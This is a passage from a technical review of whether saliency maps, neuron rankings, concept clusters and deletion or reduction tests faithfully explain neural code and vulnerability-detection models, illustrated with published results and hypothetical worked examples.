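HiResCAM has a guarantee for convolutional networks whose last convolutional layer feeds directly into a single fully connected layer, with a weight for each activation. The gradients are then those weights, so HiResCAM's products are the terms that the network adds up to get the class score, apart from the bias. If the network averages each feature map first, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM both match CAM, so Grad-CAM has no error to correct. If the network ends in several fully connected layers, HiResCAM has no guarantee either, and Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method with a guarantee for every convolutional network.

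The proof doesn't cover transformers, or the node vectors of *Devign*, which further layers process. VulCNN is more promising because it passes only the largest value from each filter to one final layer, so the gradient equals the output weight at that value's position and zero everywhere else. In the earlier example, where a filter produced 3.0 at the `strncat` line and 2.9 at the call to `FUN2`, HiResCAM would give `strncat` the whole contribution and `FUN2` nothing, which matches how the network computed the score. But removing the `strncat` line would lower the filter's largest value only to 2.9, so an exact breakdown of a score doesn't predict the effect of deleting a line.

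Draelos and Carin also measured how far Grad-CAM's maps were from the correct breakdown on 1,449 photographs, using two networks that met the conditions of their proof. The average distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the network and the kind of object. HiResCAM's distance was always zero, but only because the correct breakdown is the HiResCAM map, so the experiment does not independently test HiResCAM.

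Grad-CAM nevertheless did slightly better at outlining objects. Its overlap with the true outlines was 29.4 per cent on one network and 31.8 on the other, against 28.9 and 29.1 for HiResCAM. Online workers compared the two methods' maps for 250 images, and for most classes they judged Grad-CAM's maps, though less accurate, to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Draelos and Carin argue against judging an explanation by its overlap with the object, because a network may recognise a train by its tracks.

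HiResCAM still relies on gradients, which measure only the effect of small changes. Kakkad and colleagues point out that a prediction may stop changing with its input. Suppose a function contains two unchecked copy operations, each with an activation of 1, and the detector's score is the sum of the activations, capped at 1. A small change to either activation leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero and the map is blank, even though removing both operations would lower the score to 0.

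### Highlights on input that the network cannot use

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested for this kind of error by building an image classifier that can't use the bottom of the picture. They permanently set to zero the weights that connect the lower nine of the last layer's fourteen rows to the rest of the network. Because filters overlap, the top five rows are still affected by some of the picture below them, but the bottom 24 per cent of the picture can't affect the prediction. The classifier's top five guesses still included the right answer 87.0 per cent of the time, compared with 90.4 per cent for the same network without the restriction.

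They then made two sets of 100 pictures, each showing one animal in the upper part and another of the same species in the dead zone. For each saliency map, they divided the magnitude of the scores in the dead zone by the magnitude of the whole map, measuring each as the square root of the sum of squared scores. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7 and 21.6 per cent on the two sets, and Grad-CAM++ nearly 29 per cent on both. A map that was equally bright everywhere would get about 49 per cent, so Grad-CAM did give higher scores to the part of the picture that the network could use, but it still highlighted the dead zone, where there should have been no highlights.

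HiResCAM scored zero on both sets, but its maps were blank over the lower 61 per cent of the image. Overlapping filters still allowed the network to use more than half of that area. A blank region on a HiResCAM map therefore doesn't prove that the network ignored the input there, even when the map correctly accounts for the final layer.

A similar test would be easy to run on a convolutional code detector. A researcher could cut the connections from the last few positions of every function, retrain the detector, and count how often its maps highlight lines that can no longer affect the score.

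### Classifiers that read only the first token

CodeBERT-style transformer classifiers have a dead zone even when no one builds one in deliberately, because they use only the final vector of the first token, the marker. In the example below, each token's final vector has two numbers, and the class score is the first number in the marker's vector, which is 2.

| | Marker | `strcpy` | `buf` | `;` |
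|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final vector | (2, 1) | (4, 0) | (0, 3) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Contribution to the score | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

Averaging the gradients over all four tokens gives weights of (0.25, 0). Multiplying these by the vector at `strcpy` gives 0.25 × 4 = 1, the highest score on the map. Yet changing that vector from (4, 0) to (400, 0) would raise the Grad-CAM score at `strcpy` to 100 but leave the class score at 2. HiResCAM would correctly give the code tokens zero, but its map would highlight only the marker, which is not useful to a programmer.

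Cheng (2025), who proposes an alternative method, GradToken, notes that this design leaves the other tokens in the last layer untrained. CodeBERT differs slightly because its original training used those tokens' final vectors to recover hidden tokens. Fine-tuning it as a classifier adds no training objective for those vectors, so a high score for one of those tokens could reflect the earlier task.

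The choice of which gradients to average may not change benchmark results much. *LeGrad* (2024) compared Grad-CAM with and without the marker's gradient on an image transformer. Including it gave slightly better results, and the paper describes both versions as valid. But a good benchmark result doesn't show that the highlighted vectors could affect the prediction.

Taking the vectors from just before the last attention step avoids the dead zone. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the marker's final value is just a weighted average of one number from each token:

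| | Marker | `strcpy` | `buf` | `;` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value before attention | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Contribution to the score | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0 |

The contributions again add up to 2, and now `buf` contributes the most. If the attention weights stay fixed, they are also the gradients, so every token with a positive weight can affect the score.

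The averaging error remains, though. Attention weights add up to 1, so their average over four tokens is 0.25 whichever token receives the most attention. Swapping the weights of `strcpy` and `buf` would cut the score from 2 to 1 but leave the Grad-CAM map unchanged. In a real transformer, the attention weights also depend on the vectors, which adds other terms to the gradient, but averaging the original term still loses the information about which tokens the marker attended to.

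Using an earlier layer also doesn't settle which token a position stands for. By the last attention step of a twelve-layer model, every vector has already passed through eleven earlier layers. If each layer kept 80 per cent of a token's own content and took the rest from other tokens, only about 9 per cent of the original would remain. Real models don't mix at a fixed rate, but Wall and colleagues also note that vectors deeper in the network often no longer correspond to a particular place in the input. Going back to the first layer makes the positions clearer, but then Grad-CAM has to approximate nearly the whole network as a weighted sum.

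### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a saliency method depends on what a model has learned. The first replaces the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. In both tests the altered network lacks the knowledge that the map is supposed to explain, so its maps should differ substantially from those of the normally trained network.

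Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every layer of the network was random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. The equivalent for code would be a syntax highlighter. Its colouring of `strcpy` and `char` in `save_name` might look like an explanation, whatever the code model had learned.

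This result weakens part of the case for Grad-CAM, because the workers in the original user studies saw pictures from Guided Grad-CAM, the variant that failed. Those pictures can still contain some information from the ordinary Grad-CAM map, but the fine detail that made them easy to read came mostly from the photograph.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition for any explanation method. The test requires a map to depend on the weights, but not to depend on them correctly. For example, if the weights of the detector with gradients of 3 and −1 changed to −2 and 1, the average gradient would become −0.5 and the final map would go blank. Grad-CAM would therefore pass, even though the original map ranked the two lines in the wrong order. The image classifier with a dead zone is a more realistic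 case. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that Grad-CAM had passed these tests, but it still highlighted parts of the picture that the network couldn't use.

The conclusion can also depend on how researchers compare the maps. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM, a measure of visual similarity, among other measures. By SSIM, Grad-CAM and the two guided methods were among the methods whose maps changed least on their largest network. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after they randomized several parts of the network, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the originals.

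*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes also depends on the pictures used. Its tests used pictures with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and separate models trained to name one or the other. A good map should highlight the object that determines the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed, so the paper concludes that these tests give no reason to prefer one to the other. No result on photographs therefore shows how Grad-CAM behaves on a code transformer.

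### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The corresponding objection to activation differences is that a single neuron may not stand for a single property. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) calls neurons polysemantic if they respond to many unrelated features. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each feature. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains that superposition produces polysemantic neurons because, if a layer responds to many more features than it has neurons, the average neuron must respond to more than one.

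Here is how two neurons might represent three features of C functions:

| Feature in the function | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Date formatting | 1 | 0 |
| Matrix multiplication | 0 | 1 |
| Unchecked copy | 1 | 1 |

Both neurons would show an activation difference of 1 between functions that contain an unchecked copy and functions with none of these features. An analyst might label neuron 1 an "unchecked copy" neuron, but it responds just as strongly to date formatting. When both neurons are active, they identify the copy, except in functions that both format dates and multiply matrices. This ambiguity may cause few errors if such functions are rare.

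*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this behaviour in small artificial networks, which developed both polysemantic neurons and neurons with one clear meaning. It notes that real networks also contain both, often in the same layer, and that neurons in the first feed-forward layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic. The paper is cautious about how far its other findings, especially the exact geometry of the combinations, apply to real networks.

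*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports that, in real language models, no single neuron was reserved for a phrase such as "social security". Several neurons responded to the phrase, but each also responded to many other inputs, some perhaps more strongly. Those other inputs differed from neuron to neuron, so adding the neurons' activations together made the phrase stand out. Someone who looked only at each neuron's strongest responses could have missed the phrase.

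A neuron's strongest responses can also mislead because the pattern they suggest may depend on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examines the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. In one dataset, these sentences suggested a pattern involving song titles. In another, which contained 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, they had nothing to do with song titles. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, reports that the neurons in the 2021 study showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

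The same doubt applies to the earlier finding about neuron 519 in a small Python model. The neuron's five strongest responses were all to numbers, but they came from particular samples of code. A researcher should repeat the search on code from other sources, such as scientific programs and web servers, before calling it a number neuron.

Some neurons may be less prone to this problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons tied to predicting a particular next token should behave consistently in different contexts. For each neuron in the study, the prompts that activated it most strongly came from at least two parts of a varied text collection. The paper concedes that a neuron could still mislead if, for example, it responded strongly only to ordinary prose. The argument also applies better to a neuron that makes `strcpy` a likely next word than to one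 that is supposed to detect a missing length check.

Another reply is that researchers have chosen the wrong unit. The survey says that BERT still had meaningful directions across datasets, meaning combinations of neurons whose total changed in a consistent way, despite the illusion with single neurons. For the numbers in a token's vector, there is also a mathematical reason to doubt that each one is a natural unit. If a layer receives a vector $h$ and multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$, then for any rotation $R$

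$$W h = (W R^{\top})(R h)$$

Rotating the activation vector and adjusting the weights to match leaves the model's output the same. A difference of (1, 1) between two programs could become (1.41, 0), so two neurons that ranked equally would now rank as one important and one irrelevant. The normalisation steps in a transformer limit which rotations preserve the output. The argument is also weaker for the hidden units of the feed-forward network, because a function such as ReLU acts on each unit separately.

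Training networks to have neurons that are easier to interpret has only partly worked. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes an alternative activation function that increased the number of neurons with a single meaning but made the others harder to interpret.

### Grouping vectors into concepts

In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) group whole token vectors instead of ranking neurons. They ran 30,000 pieces of code through CodeBERT, UniXcoder and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, and sorted the vectors with K-means. This method assigns each vector to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups settle. Because K-means uses distances between whole vectors, it can find a concept spread over many neurons, and rotating the vectors doesn't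 change the groups.

With 350 clusters, the tokens in some clusters shared only a spelling pattern, such as variable names ending in 1. Others shared a grammatical role, such as `public`, `private` and `protected`, or a purpose, such as the mathematical functions `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow`. In CodeBERT before fine-tuning, at least 90 per cent of the tokens had the same syntactic label in 328 of the 350 clusters. A cluster containing only the word `public` would meet that threshold automatically, so the figure is less impressive than it looks. Sharma and colleagues removed very common tokens, such as `int` and the opening brace, which otherwise dominated the clusters.

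Clusters can help to interpret a highlighted token, unlike a list of neurons. A `<` highlighted by a saliency map could be a comparison, the start of a type parameter or part of the `<?` that opens a block of PHP. Sharma and colleagues find the highlighted tokens with integrated gradients, then train a small classifier to match each token's vector to a cluster. If the cluster also contains `>`, `==` and `!=`, the model is probably representing `<` as a comparison.

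Three researchers judged whether the highlighted token and its cluster helped to explain a model that identifies programming languages. The token alone was enough to indicate the language in 24.3 per cent of cases, the cluster helped in another 37.0 per cent, and neither helped in the remaining 38.7 per cent. These judgements measure whether an explanation seems plausible to people, not whether it is faithful to how the model reasons. Sharma and colleagues add that the highlights were unstable on a harder task, detecting code that won't compile.

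The clusters are fairly stable when someone rewrites the code without changing what it does. Sharma and colleagues measured the overlap between two versions of a cluster as the number of tokens they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. The overlap averaged about 0.71, but it was 0.67 after renaming variables and as low as 0.53 after reordering statements. Even renaming variables therefore left about a third of the tokens in only one version, so a concept's boundaries depend partly on names.

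The concept names can also be wrong. A language model wrote most of them, and when its instructions left out the surrounding code, it called `<` an "Opening Bracket" where the symbol set a limit on a type. A more basic problem is that clusters of final-layer vectors can describe representations that a classifier doesn't use. If the classifier reads only the marker, the final vector at `<` can't affect its answer, even if that vector fits the cluster of comparisons well.

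### From a ranking to an operation

Even a correct list of important tokens, neurons or concepts doesn't explain what the model does with them. Knowing that a model represents `<` as a comparison doesn't show which values it compares or what it infers from the result.

Two hypothetical detectors both check whether a function has a fixed-size buffer (*a*) and whether it makes an unlimited copy (*b*). For `save_name`, each property has a value of 1 and appears at one position in its own feature map. The first detector multiplies the two values and the second adds them. Both flag any function that scores above 0.5.

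| | First detector, *a* × *b* | Second detector, *a* + *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Score for `save_name` | 1 | 2 |
| Gradients for *a* and *b* | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient × activation | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Score without the fixed-size buffer | 0 | 1 |

If each network first adds up the values in each feature map, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give both detectors the same map, with equal scores for the buffer and the copy. Ranking neurons by their activation difference from a harmless function, multiplied by the gradient, would also give the same result for both. Yet the first detector flags only functions that have both properties, while the second flags any function that has either. An analyst could tell that the first detector doesn't simply add the two properties, because the contributions add up to 2 and its score is 1, but not what it does instead.

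Faults caused by missing code are even harder to explain this way. The fault in `save_name` is a missing length check, so a saliency map has no token to highlight for it. A detector that recognised the missing check might store that information in the vector at `strcpy`, but the resulting highlight could look exactly like one from a detector that reacts to `strcpy` wherever it appears.

Supporters can fairly reply that a map doesn't have to describe the whole computation. Draelos and Carin claim only that HiResCAM identifies the locations a network used, and an analyst can use a short list of locations to decide what to test next. In the example, the map would direct the analyst to the buffer and the copy. Rerunning each detector without the fixed-size buffer would give scores of 0 and 1, revealing a difference that neither the map nor the neuron ranking could show.

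## Does the prediction change when the highlighted code is removed or rewritten?

If a model relied on the code that a saliency map highlights, removing that code should change the prediction. In a deletion test, an analyst masks the highest-scored tokens, runs the model again and measures how much the class score falls. The test shows only whether the highlighted code affected the score, but an analyst can't use a map that fails it to support a stronger claim about the model.

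### Masking the highest-scored tokens

Suppose a detector gives the first version of `save_name` a "vulnerable" score of 2.1, and the Grad-CAM map gives the highest scores to `strcpy`, the `input` inside the call, and the 24. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Tokens masked | Average score afterwards | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | |
| The three highest-scored | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Any three, at random | 1.7 | 0.4 |
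| Three random names or numbers | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The fall of 1.5 means little on its own, because masking any part of such a short function disturbs the model. Masking random tokens gives a baseline. But 12 of the function's 22 tokens are punctuation, which may carry little information, so choosing from all the tokens makes the baseline weak. The map's advantage over random masking shrinks from 1.1 to 0.6 when the random choice is limited to names and numbers.

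Researchers usually repeat the test, masking more tokens each time, and plot the scores. If the map is faithful, the score should drop steeply at the start. They can also keep only the highlighted tokens and check whether the score stays high. The two tests can give conflicting results. If a function had two unchecked copy operations, masking one might not change the score, although either one alone would keep it high.

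### Code with holes

Deleting `buf` from `strcpy(buf, input);` leaves `strcpy(, input);`, invalid C that a detector trained on real functions has probably never processed. The score might fall because the detector relied on `buf`, or because the input is unlike its training data. *Robin* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) raises this as a general objection to methods that delete features and measure the change in prediction. Random deletions control for this only partly, because some deletions produce stranger code than others. Deleting `strcpy`, for instance, leaves `(buf, input);`, a valid C statement that does nothing.

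Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019 called ROAR (remove and retrain). *WheaCha* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) describes the method as replacing the highest-scored part of every training example with an uninformative value, training a new model, and testing it on examples altered in the same way. Because the new model was trained on altered examples, any loss of accuracy should come from the missing information.

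Results after retraining can also be ambiguous, though. If masking cuts a detector's accuracy from 80 to 55 per cent, but only to 74 per cent after retraining, the masks may simply have confused the original detector. Or the original may have relied on the masked tokens, while the retrained one learned to use the length of the function instead. Wang and colleagues identify the underlying problem, which is that the retrained model is not the one the explanation described. The retrained model could also infer the answer from the position of the masks, for example if they appeared in front of an opening bracket mainly in vulnerable functions.

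Another reply is to make edits that keep the program valid. An analyst could replace `strcpy(buf, input);` with `buf[0] = '\0';`, which stores an empty string. Both statements have seven tokens, so the function's length stays the same. The prediction might change because of the new statement rather than the loss of the old one, so several replacements are worth trying.

Edits can also add code, unlike deletion tests. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, by Cito, Dillig and colleagues, looks for minimal changes to a program that reverse the model's prediction. For `save_name`, such a search could in principle return a change that adds the missing length check.

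### Twelve explainers on three graph detectors

In *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery*, Ganz, Härterich and colleagues (2021) rebuilt three vulnerability detectors that take programs as graphs and applied deletion tests to CAM and Grad-CAM.

| Detector | Code | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Devign* | 12,000 C functions from FFmpeg and QEMU, half of them vulnerable | 55.68% | 0.686 |
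| Reveal | C and C++ functions from Chromium and Debian | 84.66% | 0.583 |
| BGNN4VD | 2,000 Java samples, half of them vulnerable | 88.05% | 0.870 |

Their version of *Devign* hardly beats guessing, so there may be little for any method to explain.

They compared nine general explanation methods with three designed for graph networks. The general ones were CAM, Grad-CAM, plain gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and excitation backpropagation. The graph methods were GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and Graph-LRP. They used random scores as a baseline.

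None of the three detectors ends with the plain average and linear layer that make CAM exact. Ganz and colleagues also describe Grad-CAM as multiplying gradients by activations at the last graph layer, without mentioning that the gradients are averaged first. If they skipped that step, they tested something closer to HiResCAM.

Four of their criteria produce a score for each method and detector:

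- **Descriptive accuracy** is the deletion test. They removed between 1 and 75 per cent of the nodes, highest-scored first, and measured the area under the curve of lost accuracy (lost F1 for *Devign*).
- **Structural robustness** is the share of the top 10 per cent of nodes that stay there after random deletion of edges from the graph.
- **Contrastivity** measures how much the types of highlighted nodes differ between vulnerable and safe code.
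- **Sparsity** is high when most nodes have scores close to zero.

| Criterion | Detector | CAM | Grad-CAM | Best of the twelve | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive accuracy | *Devign* | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.31 (integrated gradients) | 0.08 |
| | Reveal | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.29 (CAM) | 0.18 |
| | BGNN4VD | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.34 (SmoothGrad) | 0.19 |
| Robustness | *Devign* | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.71 (integrated gradients) | 0.07 |
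| | Reveal | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.72 (integrated gradients) | 0.07 |
| | BGNN4VD | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.72 (integrated gradients) | 0.08 |
| Contrastivity | *Devign* | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 (Graph-LRP) | 0.12 |
| | Reveal | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.35 (Graph-LRP) | 0.40 |
| | BGNN4VD | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.30 (SmoothGrad) | 0.18 |
| Sparsity | *Devign* | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.81 (PGExplainer) | 0.51 |
| | Reveal | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.73 (both GNNExplainer and PGExplainer) | 0.52 |
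| | BGNN4VD | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.83 (GNNExplainer) | 0.51 |

Neither CAM nor Grad-CAM was reliable in the deletion test, because how well each did depended heavily on the detector. Grad-CAM came third of twelve on Devign and second on BGNN4VD, but tied for last on Reveal, where deleting random nodes affected predictions more than deleting the nodes Grad-CAM highlighted. CAM came first on Reveal and second on Devign, but tied for last on BGNN4VD.

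The Reveal result may partly reflect the use of accuracy as the measure. Reveal's accuracy, together with its precision and recall of about 58 per cent each, implies that only about 18.5 per cent of the test functions were vulnerable. If deletions made the detector call every function safe, it would still be about 81.5 per cent accurate, a loss of about three points. Accuracy also penalises a map that correctly explains a mistake. If a harmless logging call caused a false alarm and the map highlighted that call, deleting it would correct the prediction and raise accuracy. Measuring the fall in the class score would avoid both problems.

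Contrastivity uses the chi-square distance. With $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the share of highlighted nodes of type $i$ in vulnerable and safe code,

$$\chi^2(x, y) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i \frac{(x_i - y_i)^2}{x_i + y_i}$$

For example, if the highlighted nodes are 60 per cent calls and 40 per cent names in vulnerable code, but 40 per cent calls and 60 per cent names in safe code, the distance is (0.04/1 + 0.04/1)/2 = 0.04. The distance ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the highlights have no node types in common.

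Random scores beat every method on contrastivity for Devign and Reveal. Randomly chosen highlights reflect everything in a function, so they will differ between the classes whenever the code does. High contrastivity is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness. On the Java data, Ganz and colleagues' results put five of the general methods above the random baseline, including CAM and Grad-CAM, although they write that all of them fell below it.

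The methods with very low contrastivity scores gave most of their relevance to the root nodes at the top of each graph. Deleting those nodes lowered accuracy by only 8 per cent for BGNN4VD and 5 per cent for Reveal, and did not lower it for Devign. The researchers take this as a hint that the explanations focus on the root nodes but the models do not.

Grad-CAM's robustness was far above random but usually well below that of integrated gradients. Grad-CAM's sparsity on Reveal was 0.14, which means most nodes had scores far from zero. This makes a map hard to use on graphs with a median of 333 nodes.

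The CAM methods do better on the remaining criteria. Stability is how little descriptive accuracy and sparsity vary over five runs. These scores don't vary for CAM and Grad-CAM, which involve no random choices, while PGExplainer's sparsity on the Java data had a standard deviation of 0.14. Grad-CAM took 0.08 to 0.16 seconds per graph, compared with 4 to 9 for GNNExplainer and 19 to 33 for Graph-LRP.

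Ganz and colleagues conclude that CAM, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had the best combination of descriptive accuracy and speed. They still recommend GNNExplainer or PGExplainer for locating vulnerabilities, because those methods gave sparser results and put more weight on edges that carry data or control flow. SmoothGrad did best in the deletion test on the Java data, but it highlighted only syntax-tree edges, in both vulnerable and safe code. The researchers suspect that the detectors had learned spurious cues, in which case SmoothGrad may have accurately shown what the flawed detectors relied on.

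### Shrinking a program while the prediction holds

Program reduction deletes as much of a program as it can without changing the model's prediction, so the code that remains is enough to produce that prediction. It doesn't need a saliency map. *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification* (Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour, 2021) introduces SIVAND, a tool that does this with a debugging technique normally used to shrink inputs that crash a program.

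SIVAND first splits the program in two and tests whether either half alone gets the same prediction. If neither does, it tries removing one part at a time. If that fails too, it splits the program into smaller parts. It stops when removing any single remaining token would change the prediction.

One of their examples is an Android method of two statements that code2vec, a model that predicts a method's name from its body, correctly named `onCreate`. Deleting single characters as well as tokens reduced it to this:

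```java
d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}
```

The probability of the correct method name fell only from 1.0 to 0.79 when the code no longer contained any sign of Android or the word `super`, which would tell a programmer that the method extends another of the same name. The model needed little more than the name itself, which appeared in a call inside the body.

On average, SIVAND removed 62 per cent of the tokens from methods given to code2vec without changing the prediction, and 61 per cent for a related model, code2seq. For two models that detect where a Python programmer has used the wrong variable, the tool had to keep all the variables, but it removed 94 per cent of the other tokens for a recurrent network and 89 per cent for a transformer. Inputs could be shrunk about as much when the prediction was wrong (65 per cent) as when it was correct (63 per cent), so a large reduction wasn't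 a sign of error.

Rabin and colleagues, who didn't test Grad-CAM, compared the surviving tokens with those that received the most attention. The average overlap was 64 per cent for code2vec, 73 per cent for code2seq and 86 per cent for the transformer. Some overlap would occur by chance, particularly for the two naming models, whose reduced programs kept over a third of their tokens.

Reduction can also produce unnatural inputs. The naming models accept only code that parses, but only about a tenth of the candidates that SIVAND generated did. In *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models*, Rabin, Hussain and Alipour (2022) instead removed whole branches of the syntax tree, so every candidate followed the language's grammar. This removed about 20 per cent more tokens than SIVAND in roughly half the time. However, code that follows the grammar can still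 look unlike anything a person would write.

The 2022 experiments also showed that the same input can be reduced in several ways without changing the prediction. For a method that code2seq named `main`, deleting characters left an identifier called `Main` in the body, deleting tokens left the argument `args`, and deleting branches left the method's signature. Each remainder was enough for the prediction, so none of them can be singled out as the code that the model used. This study didn't include Grad-CAM either.

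### Code that is both sufficient and necessary

Wang and colleagues argue that SIVAND can keep code that the prediction doesn't depend on. In their example, a method adds an item to a list and then writes a log message, and a graph network correctly predicts the method's name, `addItem`. The network makes the same prediction from the statement `log("Add item;");` alone, but deleting that statement from the full method barely changes the network's probabilities.

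The WheaCha method divides a program into "wheat", the features responsible for the prediction, and "chaff", the rest. The wheat must be the smallest piece of code that preserves the prediction when it stands alone and changes the prediction when it is removed. In this example, the wheat is `mItems.add();`, a call without its arguments.

To find the wheat, the software tests single statements first, then pairs, then larger groups. It then removes parts of the chosen statements or replaces them with words the model has never encountered. Across more than a million programs, the software never needed more than three statements, and the average search took less than 20 seconds.

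The four models in the study were code2vec, two graph networks, and a version of CodeBERT that describes code in English. No wheat exceeded fifteen tokens, and CodeBERT's averaged about seven. In 49 per cent of CodeBERT's cases, each statement in the wheat was a single identifier. The necessity condition makes this stronger evidence of reliance on names than SIVAND's results, but it can also make the wheat larger than the model needs. For example, if either of two unchecked copies were enough for a "vulnerable" verdict, removing one wouldn't change the verdict, so the wheat would have to include both.

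To address the objection that the inputs were unnatural, Wang and colleagues generated fragments like those used in the search, had 458 students and 84 paid developers check the labels, and added the fragments to the training data. They then retrained the models and searched for the wheat again. For CodeBERT, the wheat was identical in 96.5 per cent of programs, whereas SIVAND's result stayed the same in only 41.9 per cent. Unlike ROAR, this check compares the explanations before and after retraining, so it still concerns the original model. The comparison isn't neutral, however, because the added fragments came from WheaCha's own procedure and often kept the original label, so retraining may have taught the models to rely on the wheat WheaCha had found.

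They also checked whether other explanation methods rank the wheat highly. One of these methods, SHAP, estimates each feature's contribution by combining it with different sets of other features. The table shows how often all the wheat was within a given share of the highest-scored tokens for CodeBERT.

| Share of tokens kept | Integrated gradients | Attention | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 6.2% | 42.0% | 6.2% |
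| Top 50% | 13.1% | 52.0% | 15.7% |
| Top 90% | 29.5% | 63.1% | 73.6% |

A random 90 per cent of the tokens would contain all of a seven-token wheat about 48 per cent of the time (0.9<sup>7</sup>). Integrated gradients did worse, so it must often have given some of the wheat its lowest scores. Covering every token is a strict standard, and the comparison assumes that WheaCha's answer is correct. Even so, the result suggests that anyone who reads only the brightest part of a map may miss some of the wheat. The comparison again did not include Grad-CAM.

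In the preprint's user study, 32 data scientists rated explanations that paired a method with training examples containing similar wheat. They scored these explanations 4.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 1.8 when the examples were chosen by the similarity of the whole method. They gave only 3.1 when asked whether they would feel comfortable using the model with the wheat-based explanations. Some said that an accurate explanation doesn't help much when the model relies on almost random features of the text.

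The final version has a more demanding study in which, according to its abstract in the programme of the software conference SPLASH (2023), users had to identify faulty models, such as ones that were trained on mislabelled data or had learned spurious cues. Users were far more accurate with WheaCha than with SIVAND, counterfactual explanations, integrated gradients or SHAP. This result is useful in practice, but it doesn't establish that the explanations are faithful.

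### Unstable explanations and unstable models

Semantics-preserving rewrites, such as renaming a variable, don't leave gaps in the code as removal does. Whether the saliency map should stay the same after such a rewrite depends on the model, though people often expect it to because the program still does the same thing. Suppose three hypothetical detectors score `save_name` before and after an analyst renames `buf` to `tmp`, and any score above 1 means "vulnerable".

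| How the detector works | Score before | Score after | What a faithful map does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores variable names | 2.1 | 2.1 | Stays the same |
| Adds 1.2 for the name `buf` | 2.1 | 0.9 | Stops highlighting the name |
| Takes the larger of 1.5 for `buf` and 1.4 for `strcpy` | 1.5 | 1.4 | Moves from `buf` to `strcpy` |

If the map changes for the detector that ignores names, the explanation is unstable, but if it changes for the detector that adds 1.2 for `buf`, the explanation is right and the flaw is in the model. The detector that takes the larger value is the hardest case because a faithful map has to change completely even though the prediction stays the same and the score barely changes. An analyst can't distinguish these cases by comparing maps alone, and also needs to run a deletion test on each version of the program to check whether the tokens highlighted there affect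 the score.

Li and colleagues measured how stable the explanations of two classifiers are when a program is rewritten in a different coding style. One classifier identifies which of 204 people wrote a C++ program, and the other identifies which of 104 problems a C program solves. The researchers kept only the rewrites that left the predicted class unchanged. They then compared the ten most important features before and after rewriting, dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one. If five of the ten stayed the same, the similarity would be 5/15, or 0.33.

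| Explanation method | Author classifier | Problem classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Feature deletion (Zou and colleagues) | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| LIME | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| LEMNA | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.03 |

LIME and LEMNA fit a simpler model to the classifier's behaviour near one input. They can produce different explanations when run twice on the same program, which accounts for some of their instability.

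Li and colleagues' own method, Robin, trains a separate network to pick out the important features. Its training penalises differences between the features chosen for a program and for its rewrites, so a high stability score is expected. Robin's lead also depended on the classifier. When they replaced the author classifier's recurrent layers with fully connected ones, Robin scored 0.33 and feature deletion 0.31.

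A method that always highlighted the word `main` would be perfectly stable, so stability doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Keeping only rewrites that leave the predicted class unchanged rules out the detector that adds 1.2 for `buf`, but not the one that takes the larger value.

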